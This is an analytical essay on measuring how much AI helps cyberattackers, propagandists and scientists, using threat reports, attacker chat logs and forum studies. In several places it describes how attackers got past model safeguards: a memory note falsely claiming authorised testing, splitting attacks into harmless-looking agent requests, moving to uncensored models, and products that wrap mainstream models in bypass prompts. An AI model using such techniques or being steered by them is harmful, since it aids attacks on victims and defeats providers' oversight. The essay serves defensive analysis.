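AI can also reduce the work of obtaining materials. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude and other agents to search suppliers, compare prices and draft requests for goods with both civilian and military uses. The agents did much of a procurement clerk's job, but the manager still needed suppliers who would sell and intermediaries who would ship the goods to Russia.

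### Biology

All five of Anthropic's biology cases from 2026 involve working scientists. Three concern research on viruses, and two concern toxins or venoms. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It published the cases because the research could be used for medicine or weapons, and because the users had bypassed its regional restrictions, sometimes while hiding what they were working on.

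In one case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's automated filters kept the work on its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, with some data analysis and study planning. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This could save a scientist weeks of writing, but the laboratory would still have to win the funding and do the experiments.

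These scientists had scientific training before they used Claude, and at least some appear to have had laboratories and state funding. The most likely gain is therefore time, though Anthropic has no comparison with how the same people worked without AI. Across its wider set of cases, Anthropic said the help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. In one of the five cases, a platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could see only part of the help those researchers received.

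The five cases provide almost no evidence about novices, who would lack these scientists' training and probably their laboratories. Novices are the main focus of Anthropic's biological filters and the subject of separate laboratory trials.

Intent is also much harder to judge in biology than in hacking. Someone who steals a company's database and demands money has plainly done harm, whereas a scientist studying a dangerous virus may be working on a vaccine. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It wrote that its cases were not evidence that Claude's help posed an imminent biological threat. Its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say the same of its current models.

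### Why the verdict on hacking does not carry over

A hacker can immediately use much of what a model produces. A working exploit can be copied for free and sent to a victim over the internet, and the hacker usually knows within seconds whether it worked. A propaganda article has an effect only if people read it, guidance software has to be installed in a rocket, and a research plan has to be carried out in a laboratory. AI can therefore produce far more articles, software and plans without persuading more people or leading to more weapons.

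Suppose a radio station has 20 hours of airtime a week, but its staff can fill only five. If AI writes the other 15 hours, the station broadcasts four times as much to listeners it already has. A website with no visitors would gain nothing from the same fourfold increase, so the difference in uplift comes entirely from the audience.

This affects who benefits. In hacking, Anthropic concluded that AI had levelled the field between states and small groups. In the other domains, the actors who seem to have gained most already had what AI could not supply, such as a broadcaster, a rocket or a laboratory. The clearest exception is the Bangladeshi operation, in which one man in a provincial district used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines. Videos matching his output appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread further.

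The domains differ in degree, since hackers also depend on things that AI can't easily supply, such as a victim who is willing to pay. The limits can also change with an actor's resources. Anyone who can buy cheap drones needs good software more than a factory, and a propagandist who takes over a trusted person's account doesn't have to build an audience. So even within one domain, a finding that AI gave limited help applies to a particular kind of actor with particular resources.

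## When does more speed and scale become a new ability?

AI helped hackers more than propagandists because hackers mostly lacked labour, while propagandists mostly lacked an audience. Whether extra speed and scale amount to a new ability also depends partly on what the actor lacked. They do if a lack of time, money or people was stopping the actor, but if the actor would have succeeded anyway, AI has saved them effort.

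*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the urgent problem "far more mundane" than fears about autonomous attacks suggest, because AI is making existing methods faster. That describes the methods fairly, but faster methods can still bring new results. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that AI agents can be useful without being better than people at a task, as long as they excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. But speed gives an attacker a new ability only if slowness was the obstacle.

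### Beating a deadline

Suppose an attacker needs 120 hours to build an exploit for a newly announced flaw, and the target company installs the fix after 72 hours. The attack fails because the exploit is finished too late. If AI cuts the work to 30 hours, the attacker has 42 hours left to use the exploit, so an impossible attack becomes possible. If AI cuts the work only to 80 hours, the attacker saves 40 hours but still fails.

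The attacker's deadline is when the victim installs the fix, so an analyst can't make a gain in speed look like a new ability by choosing a short deadline. Whether AI gives a new ability also depends on the attacker's other options. Two people who could split the work evenly would have finished in 60 hours, so AI gives a new ability only to an attacker who couldn't have found a partner.

Evidence that seems to support the deadline argument sometimes supports a different one, that AI eases a shortage of specialists. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) describes a system that used publicly available models to turn published Linux fixes into attacks on Android phones, which receive the same fixes later. The system produced 17 working exploits, with a median of 14.3 hours of agent work and $321 in model fees. In the eight cases where the researchers could date the fix's arrival on Google's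 Pixel phones, the median delay was 181 days. A human specialist who needed three months would also have beaten that deadline, so the limit was the number of specialists rather than their speed. The $321 excludes failed attempts, and the system tried 152 flaws to get its 17 exploits.

Deadlines also vary by victim because organisations install the same fix at different times. An attacker who has an exploit two days after the fix is released can use it against almost everyone, but by day sixty only the slowest organisations are still vulnerable. Working faster therefore brings more victims to a criminal who doesn't care which company pays, but for a spy who needs one particular ministry, it can decide whether the attack happens at all.

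Public records don't yet show AI helping attackers beat deadlines on a large scale. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, but most of that fall happened by 2023, before general-purpose hacking agents were in use. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that, for flaws the American cyber agency CISA lists as exploited, the median time from publication to listing stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026.

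These medians cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they are weak evidence about the ones attackers once gave up on. Lbath and colleagues could not tell whether defenders were keeping pace or attackers were not yet using AI at scale. Defenders may also be giving all attackers, slow and fast, more time. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations' median time to install fixes grew by 11 days in a year.

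Intruders inside a network face another deadline, because they have to finish before someone notices and shuts them out. A security team that takes a day to respond will stop an intruder who needs three days but not one who needs three hours. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this race and finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast the attacker is relative to the defender, especially when the victim has few layers of defence.

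### Making small targets pay

Cost protects small companies in a different way, by making them unprofitable to attack. Let $h$ be the hours an attempt takes, $w$ the value of an hour of the attacker's time and $p$ the chance of success. The attempt breaks even when the target is worth

$$V = \frac{w \times h}{p}$$

If an attacker's time costs $40 an hour and each attempt takes 50 hours with a 10% chance of success, a target has to be worth at least $20,000 for the attacker to break even. If AI cuts the work to 5 hours, the target has to be worth only $2,000.

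Suppose the attacker knows of one company that would pay $25,000 and forty that would each pay $5,000. At 50 hours per attempt, only the large company is worth attacking, and the expected profit is $500. At 5 hours, the expected profit is $2,300 from the large company and $300 from each small one, or $14,300 in total. Attacking all 41 companies would take about 205 hours, and more than four-fifths of the profit would come from the small companies, which were previously unprofitable to attack.

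This result assumes that AI doesn't lower the quality of the work. If the quicker attempts succeeded only 1% of the time, the break-even value would be back at $20,000. Attackers also have to pay for the AI, unless they steal access to it. A cost of $100 per attempt would raise the break-even value from $2,000 to $3,000.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. Developing an exploit costs a lot whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so criminals have mostly attacked popular software. They have also treated all victims alike, for example by encrypting everyone's files, because studying each victim takes too much labour. Carlini and colleagues expect language models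 to let criminals target obscure programs and tailor the attack to each victim.

They tested the first idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these by hand, three of them high-severity. The run cost $270, which they judged too much for flaws in such little-used software. They tested the second idea by giving a model the emails of employees at Enron, the failed energy company. The model identified one man who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use against him. Processing the full set of emails would have cost several thousand dollars, again too much at the time.

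In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make tailored attacks on small targets profitable. Three months later, Anthropic described an extortionist who had Claude set each ransom according to the victim's finances. But that attacker chose organisations that could pay large sums, so the case doesn't show that small targets have become profitable.

The cost of an attack never protected the most valuable targets. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. If labor costs $40 an hour and an attack has a 10% chance of success, a $4.4 million ransom would justify 11,000 hours of work. An attacker seeking that much money gains little from a cheaper attempt. Carlini and colleagues similarly thought that the models of 2025 would add little for states, which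 already had the resources they needed.

The word "ability" fits this argument less well than the one about deadlines. A criminal could always have spent 50 hours robbing a $5,000 company, but chose not to because it would lose money. AI creates new victims here without making the criminal more capable in the ordinary sense. For an actor with no money to lose, such as a lone hacktivist, the cost can be a real barrier. Either way, the small company is newly at risk, so the distinction matters more for describing the attacker than for protecting the victim.

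In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases speed and scale. They think the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for some stages of an attack, because those requirements have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. If the requirements fall far enough, AI that gives those groups throughput uplift also gives everyone else capability uplift. They judged that AI mainly added speed and scale, but they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of their 50 hacking challenges and is far weaker than current models.

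### Doing without a team

Some attacks need more work than one person can do. A person working full time works about 2,000 hours a year, so a 10,000-hour campaign would take them five years. Passwords stolen at the beginning would probably stop working long before the end. Five people could finish the campaign in a year, but a lone attacker would have to find four others with the right skills, pay them or share the proceeds, and trust them not to talk.

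If AI does those four people's work, the number of possible attackers grows. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill and motive to lead such a campaign, but only one in a hundred can assemble a team. Then 100 people could run one, and AI could raise that number to 10,000 without making any of them more skilled. Most would probably still not try, because the risk of prison hasn't changed.

Anthropic makes the same argument about hacking. It says the supply of skilled operators used to be one limit on cyber operations, and wrote in September 2026 that "the economics of the attacks have changed" even though the methods were familiar. It also wrote that investigators can no longer reliably tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication. If so, lone actors are producing work that would once have suggested a team.

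Records of who reports software flaws provide some indirect evidence of a larger pool. Lbath and colleagues found that public records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 in the same period of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, after their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Few records list the tools the finders used, and people who report flaws may differ from people who exploit them. But we would expect a sudden rise in newcomers if AI were doing work that used to need an experienced researcher.

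### The slowest stage sets the pace

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the total gain is large, because AI doesn't speed up every stage of an attack. Suppose a criminal can find 100 promising targets a week, break into 10, sort the stolen data from 4 and negotiate with 5. They can extort only four victims a week, because sorting is the slowest stage. If AI makes breaking in ten times faster, they still extort four. If AI also makes finding targets and sorting data ten times faster, the total rises only to five, because negotiation is now the slowest stage.

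*Constraint Migration* (2026) proves that in any chain of stages like this one, output rises only if AI improves every stage that was originally the slowest. Stages that need a human decision limit total output, however fast the other stages become.

The same limit applies to cost. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, without AI. Weaponization, which includes preparing the malware, accounted for the largest share of the cost, about 36% on average. If AI made that stage free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance, another 19%, were also free, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. These were some of the most damaging attacks since 2010, so the shares may be quite different for routine crime.

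Some of the remaining stages will be hard to speed up. People take time to open phishing emails, and large files take time to copy over a network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that defenders can slow some steps on purpose, for example by requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes important files, and that attackers may hold back to avoid setting off alarms. Criminals also have to negotiate with a victim's lawyers, and although AI can draft the messages, the company's directors still take time to decide. The criminals then have to turn the ransom into money they can spend.

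However, waiting takes much less of an attacker's time than working. A negotiation that lasts two weeks may need only three hours of the criminal's attention, so one person could run a dozen at once. Delays like this limit how soon the money arrives much more than they limit the number of victims. In the example above, negotiation would cap the total at five only if it took all of the criminal's time.

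Some attackers can also skip the slow stage. Spies don't need to collect a ransom, and a hacktivist can publish the data. A thief who is bad at negotiating can sell the stolen passwords, usually for less money. The objection therefore applies most to criminals who extort their victims. Even there, the slow stage limits the number of attacks more than it limits any single one, since the attacker who has 72 hours to use a flaw needs only one exploit to be ready in time.

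### Defenders speed up too

The other main objection is that defenders have the same tools. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical that new technologies usually tip the balance between attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a model in which the answer depends on how much both sides invest. Suppose a system contains $N$ flaws, attackers find $A$ of them and defenders find $D$, with each side searching at random. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can expect to be left with

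$$S = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers keep 9. If each side finds 50, they keep 25. If each side finds 90, they are back to 9, because the defenders have already fixed most of what the attackers find. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides used similar AI models, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that defenders fix every flaw they find, and defenders often don't. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, though the share was much higher for carefully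 selected reports. If defenders find 90 of 100 flaws but fix only a quarter of those, attackers who also find 90 can still use about 70.

Defenders are finding more software flaws. Organisations published 89,749 records of flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and Lbath and colleagues think AI helped the software's owners most. But in a sample of reports to one large disclosure programme, the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixing flaws may therefore be the slow stage for defenders, as negotiation was for the criminal in the example.

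Defenders also have more to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the most capable AI may become too expensive for defenders to run across all their systems, while attackers can afford to use it on one part. A large software company can probably pay to run it everywhere, but a dental practice with no security staff can't. The overall balance between attackers and defenders could therefore stay the same, or move towards defenders, while attackers gain new abilities against the least protected victims.

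Defenders can also take a new ability away. If the company in the first example starts installing fixes within 20 hours, an attacker who needs 30 hours can no longer get in before the fix, even though the AI hasn't changed. An attacker's ability in this sense depends partly on the victim, so a finding that AI made an attack possible one year may not hold the next.

### Naming the limit

To judge a claim that AI made someone ten times faster, a reader can ask what limit was stopping that person before and whether AI removed that limit. A good answer names a specific limit, such as a 72-hour deadline or the need for four partners. If nothing was stopping them, or if AI left the limit in place, the extra speed is at most a productivity gain. This test gives mixed results for some of the cases from the threat reports.

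| Actor | What probably limited them | Did AI remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The French agency with 70 fake news sites | Too few readers | No |
| The extortionist GTG-2002 | Too few hours for so many victims | Largely |
| The firewall attacker, at poorly protected organisations | Too little time to try so many devices | Largely |
| The firewall attacker, at well-protected organisations | Too little skill to adapt | No |
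| The spies GTG-20006, after security software caught their malware | Time and money to replace it | Perhaps, but nobody has published how long rebuilding took |
| The rocket cell in Yemen | Too few software engineers, then test flights | The first in part, the second no |

The rocket cell shows why it helps to ask what would limit a group next. With Claude, its members could write guidance software that they probably couldn't have written as quickly before, but there is no evidence that they could build a working guided rocket. Whether AI gave them a new ability depends on whether one means writing the software or building the rocket.

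## How can one tell what an actor could have done without AI?

Investigators have to know what an actor would have achieved without AI to identify the limit that AI removed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but investigators can still work out the possible answers and look for evidence that rules some out.

### What one success rate allows

The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 got into at least 14 of 42 targets. If 14 is the full count, the success rate was 33%. Suppose the same person had attacked the same 42 organisations over the same period without AI. With no further assumptions, they might have got into none of them or all of them, so AI may have raised the rate by 33 percentage points or lowered it by 67. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with AI and $p_0$ the rate without it. Since $p_0$ must lie between 0 and 1, the range for uplift is

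$$p_1 - 1 \le p_1 - p_0 \le p_1$$

This range is 100 percentage points wide whatever the success rate, so it would be just as wide if the hacktivist had got into 14,000 of 42,000 targets. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

If we assume that AI never made the hacktivist fail against a target they would otherwise have entered, uplift cannot be negative. The success rate without AI is then between 0 and 33%, so uplift is between 0 and 33 percentage points. It is 33 points if all 14 break-ins depended on AI, and 0 if the hacktivist would have got into the same 14 organisations without it.

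The assumption is usually reasonable because people can ignore bad advice, but it can fail. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer when they used it. A similar delay could make an attacker with a deadline lose a target.

Further evidence can narrow the range. Evidence that the actor could have done something without AI lowers the upper limit on AI's contribution, and evidence that they needed AI for it raises the lower limit. Suppose an investigator found that the hacktivist could have entered six of the 14 organisations with free tools and could not have entered another four without AI, leaving four uncertain. Without AI, the hacktivist would have entered between six and ten of the 14, so uplift would be between about 10 and 19 points.

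Showing that an actor can do something is much easier than showing that they can't. One past break-in shows that someone can break in, but a person with no known break-ins may never have tried or may never have been caught. Threat reports that describe an actor as unable to work without AI therefore need evidence that is harder to get.

### The earlier record

The most direct evidence is what the actor did before using AI. CyberAv3ngers, for example, had already attacked water systems with ordinary tools.

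GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms, according to Anthropic. The criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. That record suggests the criminal didn't need AI to learn how to steal data or demand money. But Anthropic did not say whether the earlier break-ins also involved AI, and if they did, they show little about what the criminal could do without it.

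An actor's record from before chatbots becomes a less reliable guide to their unaided ability every year. Chatbots have been widely available since late 2022, so a record that certainly predates them is now at least four years old, and people learn a lot in four years. Such records also exist mainly for experienced attackers, so they are least useful for judging beginners, whose ability is most in dispute.

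### Logs from attackers' own machines

A person's requests to a model also contain evidence of skill, but providers rarely publish them. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of requests it had obtained without a provider's help. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store logs on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake.

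Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, calls the collection significant but does not say how many logs or attackers it includes. The amount of material that survived varies a lot from case to case.

| Operator | What Talos recovered | Talos's assessment of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of bulk email | Five sessions | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate as a developer | A large but unreliable mailing platform |
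| French speaker stealing passwords and access keys | Instruction files, tools and stolen data, but no conversations | Intermediate as an intruder, novice to intermediate as a developer | Data from 54 systems |
| Turkish speaker mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Conversations about running servers | Intermediate as an operator, novice to intermediate as a developer | Up to 582 computers mining at once |
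| Brazilian Portuguese speaker testing websites | 64 sessions with more than 500 commands | Junior to intermediate as a security tester, weaker as a developer | 1.9 million passwords tried without a login |

Most of these people said what they wanted and left the method to the model. The email operator's instructions were sometimes as short as "u do it". The Brazilian operator knew the standard testing tools but repeatedly asked how to run the code the model had written, and asked for basic explanations of things like cookies. A Chinese-speaking operator gave goals and encouragement while the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions. The assistant found a way to reach recordings on live-camera platforms, but its later attempt to take over a server failed.

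In all four cases in the table, the person was better at the criminal or security work than at programming, so AI probably helped most with writing and repairing software. Rating these skills separately is more useful than rating the person as skilled or unskilled overall, because AI can give someone a new ability in one part of a job and only save them time in another. Axios described the French speaker as a novice-to-intermediate developer but left out that Talos considered the same person an intermediate operator, so its readers could easily overestimate how much of the operation depended on AI.

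The email operator's logs can be compared with an earlier record. Talos traced the operation's web domain to Tubely, a social site that, according to complaints from 2009 to 2011, asked new users for their email passwords and sent invitations to their contacts. Talos concluded that the same operator was behind both. If so, this person was sending unwanted email at scale more than a decade before ChatGPT, and AI added coding help on request. That help was not very good, since one method of proving that messages were genuine was broken throughout the period the logs cover, and the model spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused.

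Logs can also show that an actor used AI without showing that it helped. The Turkish-speaking operator had AI running on several servers and discussed repairs with it, but none of the recovered conversations concerned the mining software. The operator got in mainly through default or weak passwords. On this evidence, AI may have given no uplift in the mining itself.

Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built malicious tools that had limited function and then couldn't improve them, while advanced users got sophisticated results. This is plausible, but the method makes it hard to test. Talos inferred skill partly from the quality of what each person built with AI, so the link between low skill and poor results is partly built into the ratings. The sample also consists of people careless enough to leave their logs exposed,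 and careful attackers may use AI differently.

### Why a request can mislead

Asking a model a simple question doesn't prove that someone is a beginner. An experienced programmer may ask how to extract an archive because asking is quicker than remembering. Suppose that half of a group of attackers are novices and half are experts, and that 60% of the novices but only 20% of the experts ask a basic question during a session. If an attacker asks one, the chance that they are a novice rises from 50% to 75%, but a quarter of the attackers who ask are still experts.

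Some skilled attackers deliberately make their requests look simple. Talos describes Hephaestus, a set of AI tools whose operators divided their attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents so that each request looked like a small, harmless task. An investigator who saw only a few of those requests could mistake a well-organised attacker for a curious student.

With agents, investigators are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and credit the actor with the model's skill. The agent writes the code, so if a beginner's account contains a polished program, the polish is mostly the model's. Even detailed instructions to an agent may come from someone else. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen forum users requesting and advertising AI "skills", which are probably packaged instructions that a buyer can load into an agent. Attackers' descriptions of themselves are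 even less reliable. One Russian fraudster stored a note in a model's memory saying that he was a security tester whose targets had all given permission, apparently to stop the model from refusing his requests.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They found that investigators' ratings of technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of Anthropic's risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation may be low because AI makes skill matter less, or because investigators often misjudge skill, since random errors in the ratings would also weaken it. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

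An actor's corrections to the model are better evidence of their own ability than their questions, because corrections require knowledge. The email operator noticed that a report of 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered was implausible and made the model investigate. By contrast, a person seeking rewards for reporting software flaws kept telling the model to be creative and try harder but never suggested where to look. An investigator could count how often someone catches the model's mistakes and how often they accept a result that an expert would reject. These counts would still miss experts who check the model's work elsewhere.

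### When access stops

A ban is a natural experiment because the provider can compare what the actor did before and after losing access. For example, the A2Z accounts stopped posting after OpenAI cut off their operators.

Attackers can often move to another model, however. When a commercial model refused to help a Spanish-speaking attacker find weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users. Someone might have concluded from the first provider's logs alone that refusals had stopped the attack, or from the victims alone that the attacker didn't need AI.

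Attackers may also stop because someone has noticed them, as in the A2Z case. They keep whatever they have already built. In a case Talos found, a model began objecting to an operator who was flooding websites with traffic, but the tools were already finished.

Outages and usage limits might be cleaner tests because they interrupt the work without suggesting that anyone is investigating. Hughes and colleagues report that many forum users run into limits quickly. If an attacker's break-ins stop whenever the model is unavailable and resume when it returns, the operation probably depends on it. If the break-ins continue at the same pace, the attacker can work without it, at least for a few hours. But waiting for a limit to reset shows only that an attacker prefers to use AI, not that they can't work without it.

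### Similar actors and market prices

Researchers can also compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Suppose ten gangs adopt AI and their average number of victims rises from four a month to ten, while the average for ten similar gangs without AI rises from four to six. The second group's increase suggests that the first group's average would have risen by two anyway, so AI probably accounts for the other four. The estimate is too high if the gangs that adopted AI were already more ambitious.

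The larger difficulty is finding the ten gangs that don't use AI. If nearly every attacker now uses AI, few are left to compare them with, and those few may be unusual. Comparing today's attackers with those of 2021 avoids this problem, but defences and targets have changed since then.

Prices on criminal markets help establish what an actor could have bought instead of using AI. Taking them into account can lower the estimate of uplift a lot, especially for standard products. Hughes and colleagues found that authors often release their scripts for free once the scripts become less effective, so the alternative to AI may cost nothing.

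An advertised price doesn't show that the seller delivers, and prices may now reflect AI. Since January 2026, forum users have complained that prices for software services are falling and freelance work is becoming scarce. If AI is the reason, a low price in 2026 is partly evidence of what AI can do, so a fair comparison would need prices from before sellers had it.

Products sold as criminal AI cause similar confusion. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many of them were mainstream models behind a new interface, with a prompt meant to bypass safeguards. A low price for one of these reflects the cost of misusing a commercial model, and can't be used to work out what the same help costs without AI.

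### What criminals tell one another

Forums, unlike threat reports, show people who tried AI and gave up. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads that matched a list of AI-related words and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

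The researchers found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, by replacing web searches and reference sheets. Beginners got little from it compared with scripts others had already written. Experienced users often explained that users have to know enough to notice when the model is wrong. Criminals had adopted AI most successfully in work they had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and filling websites with text to earn advertising money. The researchers saw no credible account of AI finding new software flaws.

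Without AI, a forum beginner would usually have used somebody else's script, so a fair estimate of uplift compares the AI's work with that script. On this evidence, AI gave these beginners almost no uplift in many technical tasks, at least until the end of 2025.

Hughes and colleagues extended the study to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had begun using Claude on a large scale for programming. Most used it for ordinary software that supports a criminal business. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise.

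People on forums may keep their best methods to themselves, and closed groups don't appear in the data. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that real gains would have left traces, because members gain status by showing off and make money by selling tools. If AI had transformed hacking, they would expect to see tutorials and a market in AI-based attack tools, but they found almost none.

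The argument is good, but the missing market for specialised tools could mean either that AI doesn't help or that ordinary products help so much that nobody needs to buy anything extra. When forum users asked for bots that could behave like people, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The beginners' complaints are stronger evidence, because they are direct reports of failure.

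Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted AI-related words in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. The words appeared in 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments, or 0.30%. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community, five in the money-laundering community and three in the bank-fraud community. Only about 1% of content in the hacking community mentions AI, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that AI "saturates" the communities that share knowledge. Mentions are also a poor measure of use, because a fraudster who writes every email with ChatGPT may never bring it up, and a person who posts about deepfakes may only be discussing the news.

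Even counting the people who say AI helped them is difficult. Hughes and colleagues had a language model sort the threads in their study, and it labelled 106 as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. When the researchers read the threads, they found that most of those the model had picked out concerned AI and programming, but its more specific labels were almost always wrong.

### What a threat report would have to publish

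Outsiders can't put even loose bounds on uplift without knowing how many targets the actor tried and how many they entered. Anthropic published both numbers for GTG-50029 but described the number of successes for GTG-1002 only as a "handful". A useful report would also include the hours spent, which attempts failed, and why, since failures are the best evidence of the limits of the actor's own skill.

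The report would then need to state when the actor first used a model, as far as the investigators know, and what the actor had done by then. If the investigators found no earlier activity, they should say so, because readers tend to take silence as a sign of inexperience. The report should also list the other models and tools the actor used, and any activity that continued after the ban.

Full conversations could expose victims and teach other attackers, so providers have good reasons not to release them. Providers could still publish counts, such as how many times the actor corrected the model, and a few edited requests that show what the actor did and didn't understand. Anthropic's simulated examples from 2025 don't serve this purpose.

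Investigators could also replace a verdict such as "could not have done this alone" with a range and their reasons for it. For the hacktivist, they might write that the same person without AI would probably have broken into two to eight of the 42 targets, mostly through reused passwords. Other experts could then dispute a particular number.

Finally, a provider could test how well its investigators judge skill. It could give novices and professionals the same harmless hacking exercise with the same agent, then show the investigators each person's requests, without the model's replies or the results, and ask them to estimate how skilled that person is. Their judgments about real attackers would deserve little weight if they couldn't tell the two groups apart. If they usually could, the provider could publish the error rate alongside each judgment.

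## Did attackers change, or did investigators see more?

OpenAI reported in early October 2025 that its models had given hackers no novel offensive capability. About five weeks later, Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, before OpenAI's report came out. Both companies were therefore describing the same period, and the difference between their reports doesn't show that attackers learned to hand their work to AI in the meantime.

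Five explanations could account for the change from "incremental" to "orchestrated". Models may have become stronger, and AI companies had begun to sell agents that run commands themselves. Either would have changed what attackers could do. Investigators may also have become better at finding misuse, chosen more striking cases to publish, or changed what they meant by uplift. Any of these could make attackers look different even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

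### Why the two companies disagreed

Five weeks is too short for stronger models to explain the change. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would have become just under 20% longer in five weeks.

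The product matters more, because it affects how much of an attack the company can see. According to Nimmo and colleagues, the malware developer in their report took code from ChatGPT and probably assembled it elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see it. GTG-1002's operators had Claude Code run the attack. OpenAI also offered a coding agent by then, so the difference may partly reflect which attackers each company happened to find.

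The two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also judged misuse by different standards. GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard security software, so if OpenAI's investigators had compared it with public tools, they could have reached much the same verdict as in their own cases. By Anthropic's 2026 standard of speed, scale and depth, the A2Z operation of 2024 probably had large uplift, yet OpenAI described its impact as limited.

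### A year of banned accounts

The best evidence on whether attackers changed comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the person had used, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned or of attackers in general.

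The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics and 482 techniques. Most people wanted help preparing an attack. About 560 accounts, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

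| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's malicious intent is, their technical skill, any intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the product lets the person automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

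Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead to catch incomplete cases. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. If that person scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, multiplication would give 0, while addition would give 45, close to the average account's 46.8. The researchers acknowledge that their scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also don't measure uplift, because they don't estimate what the person could have done without AI.

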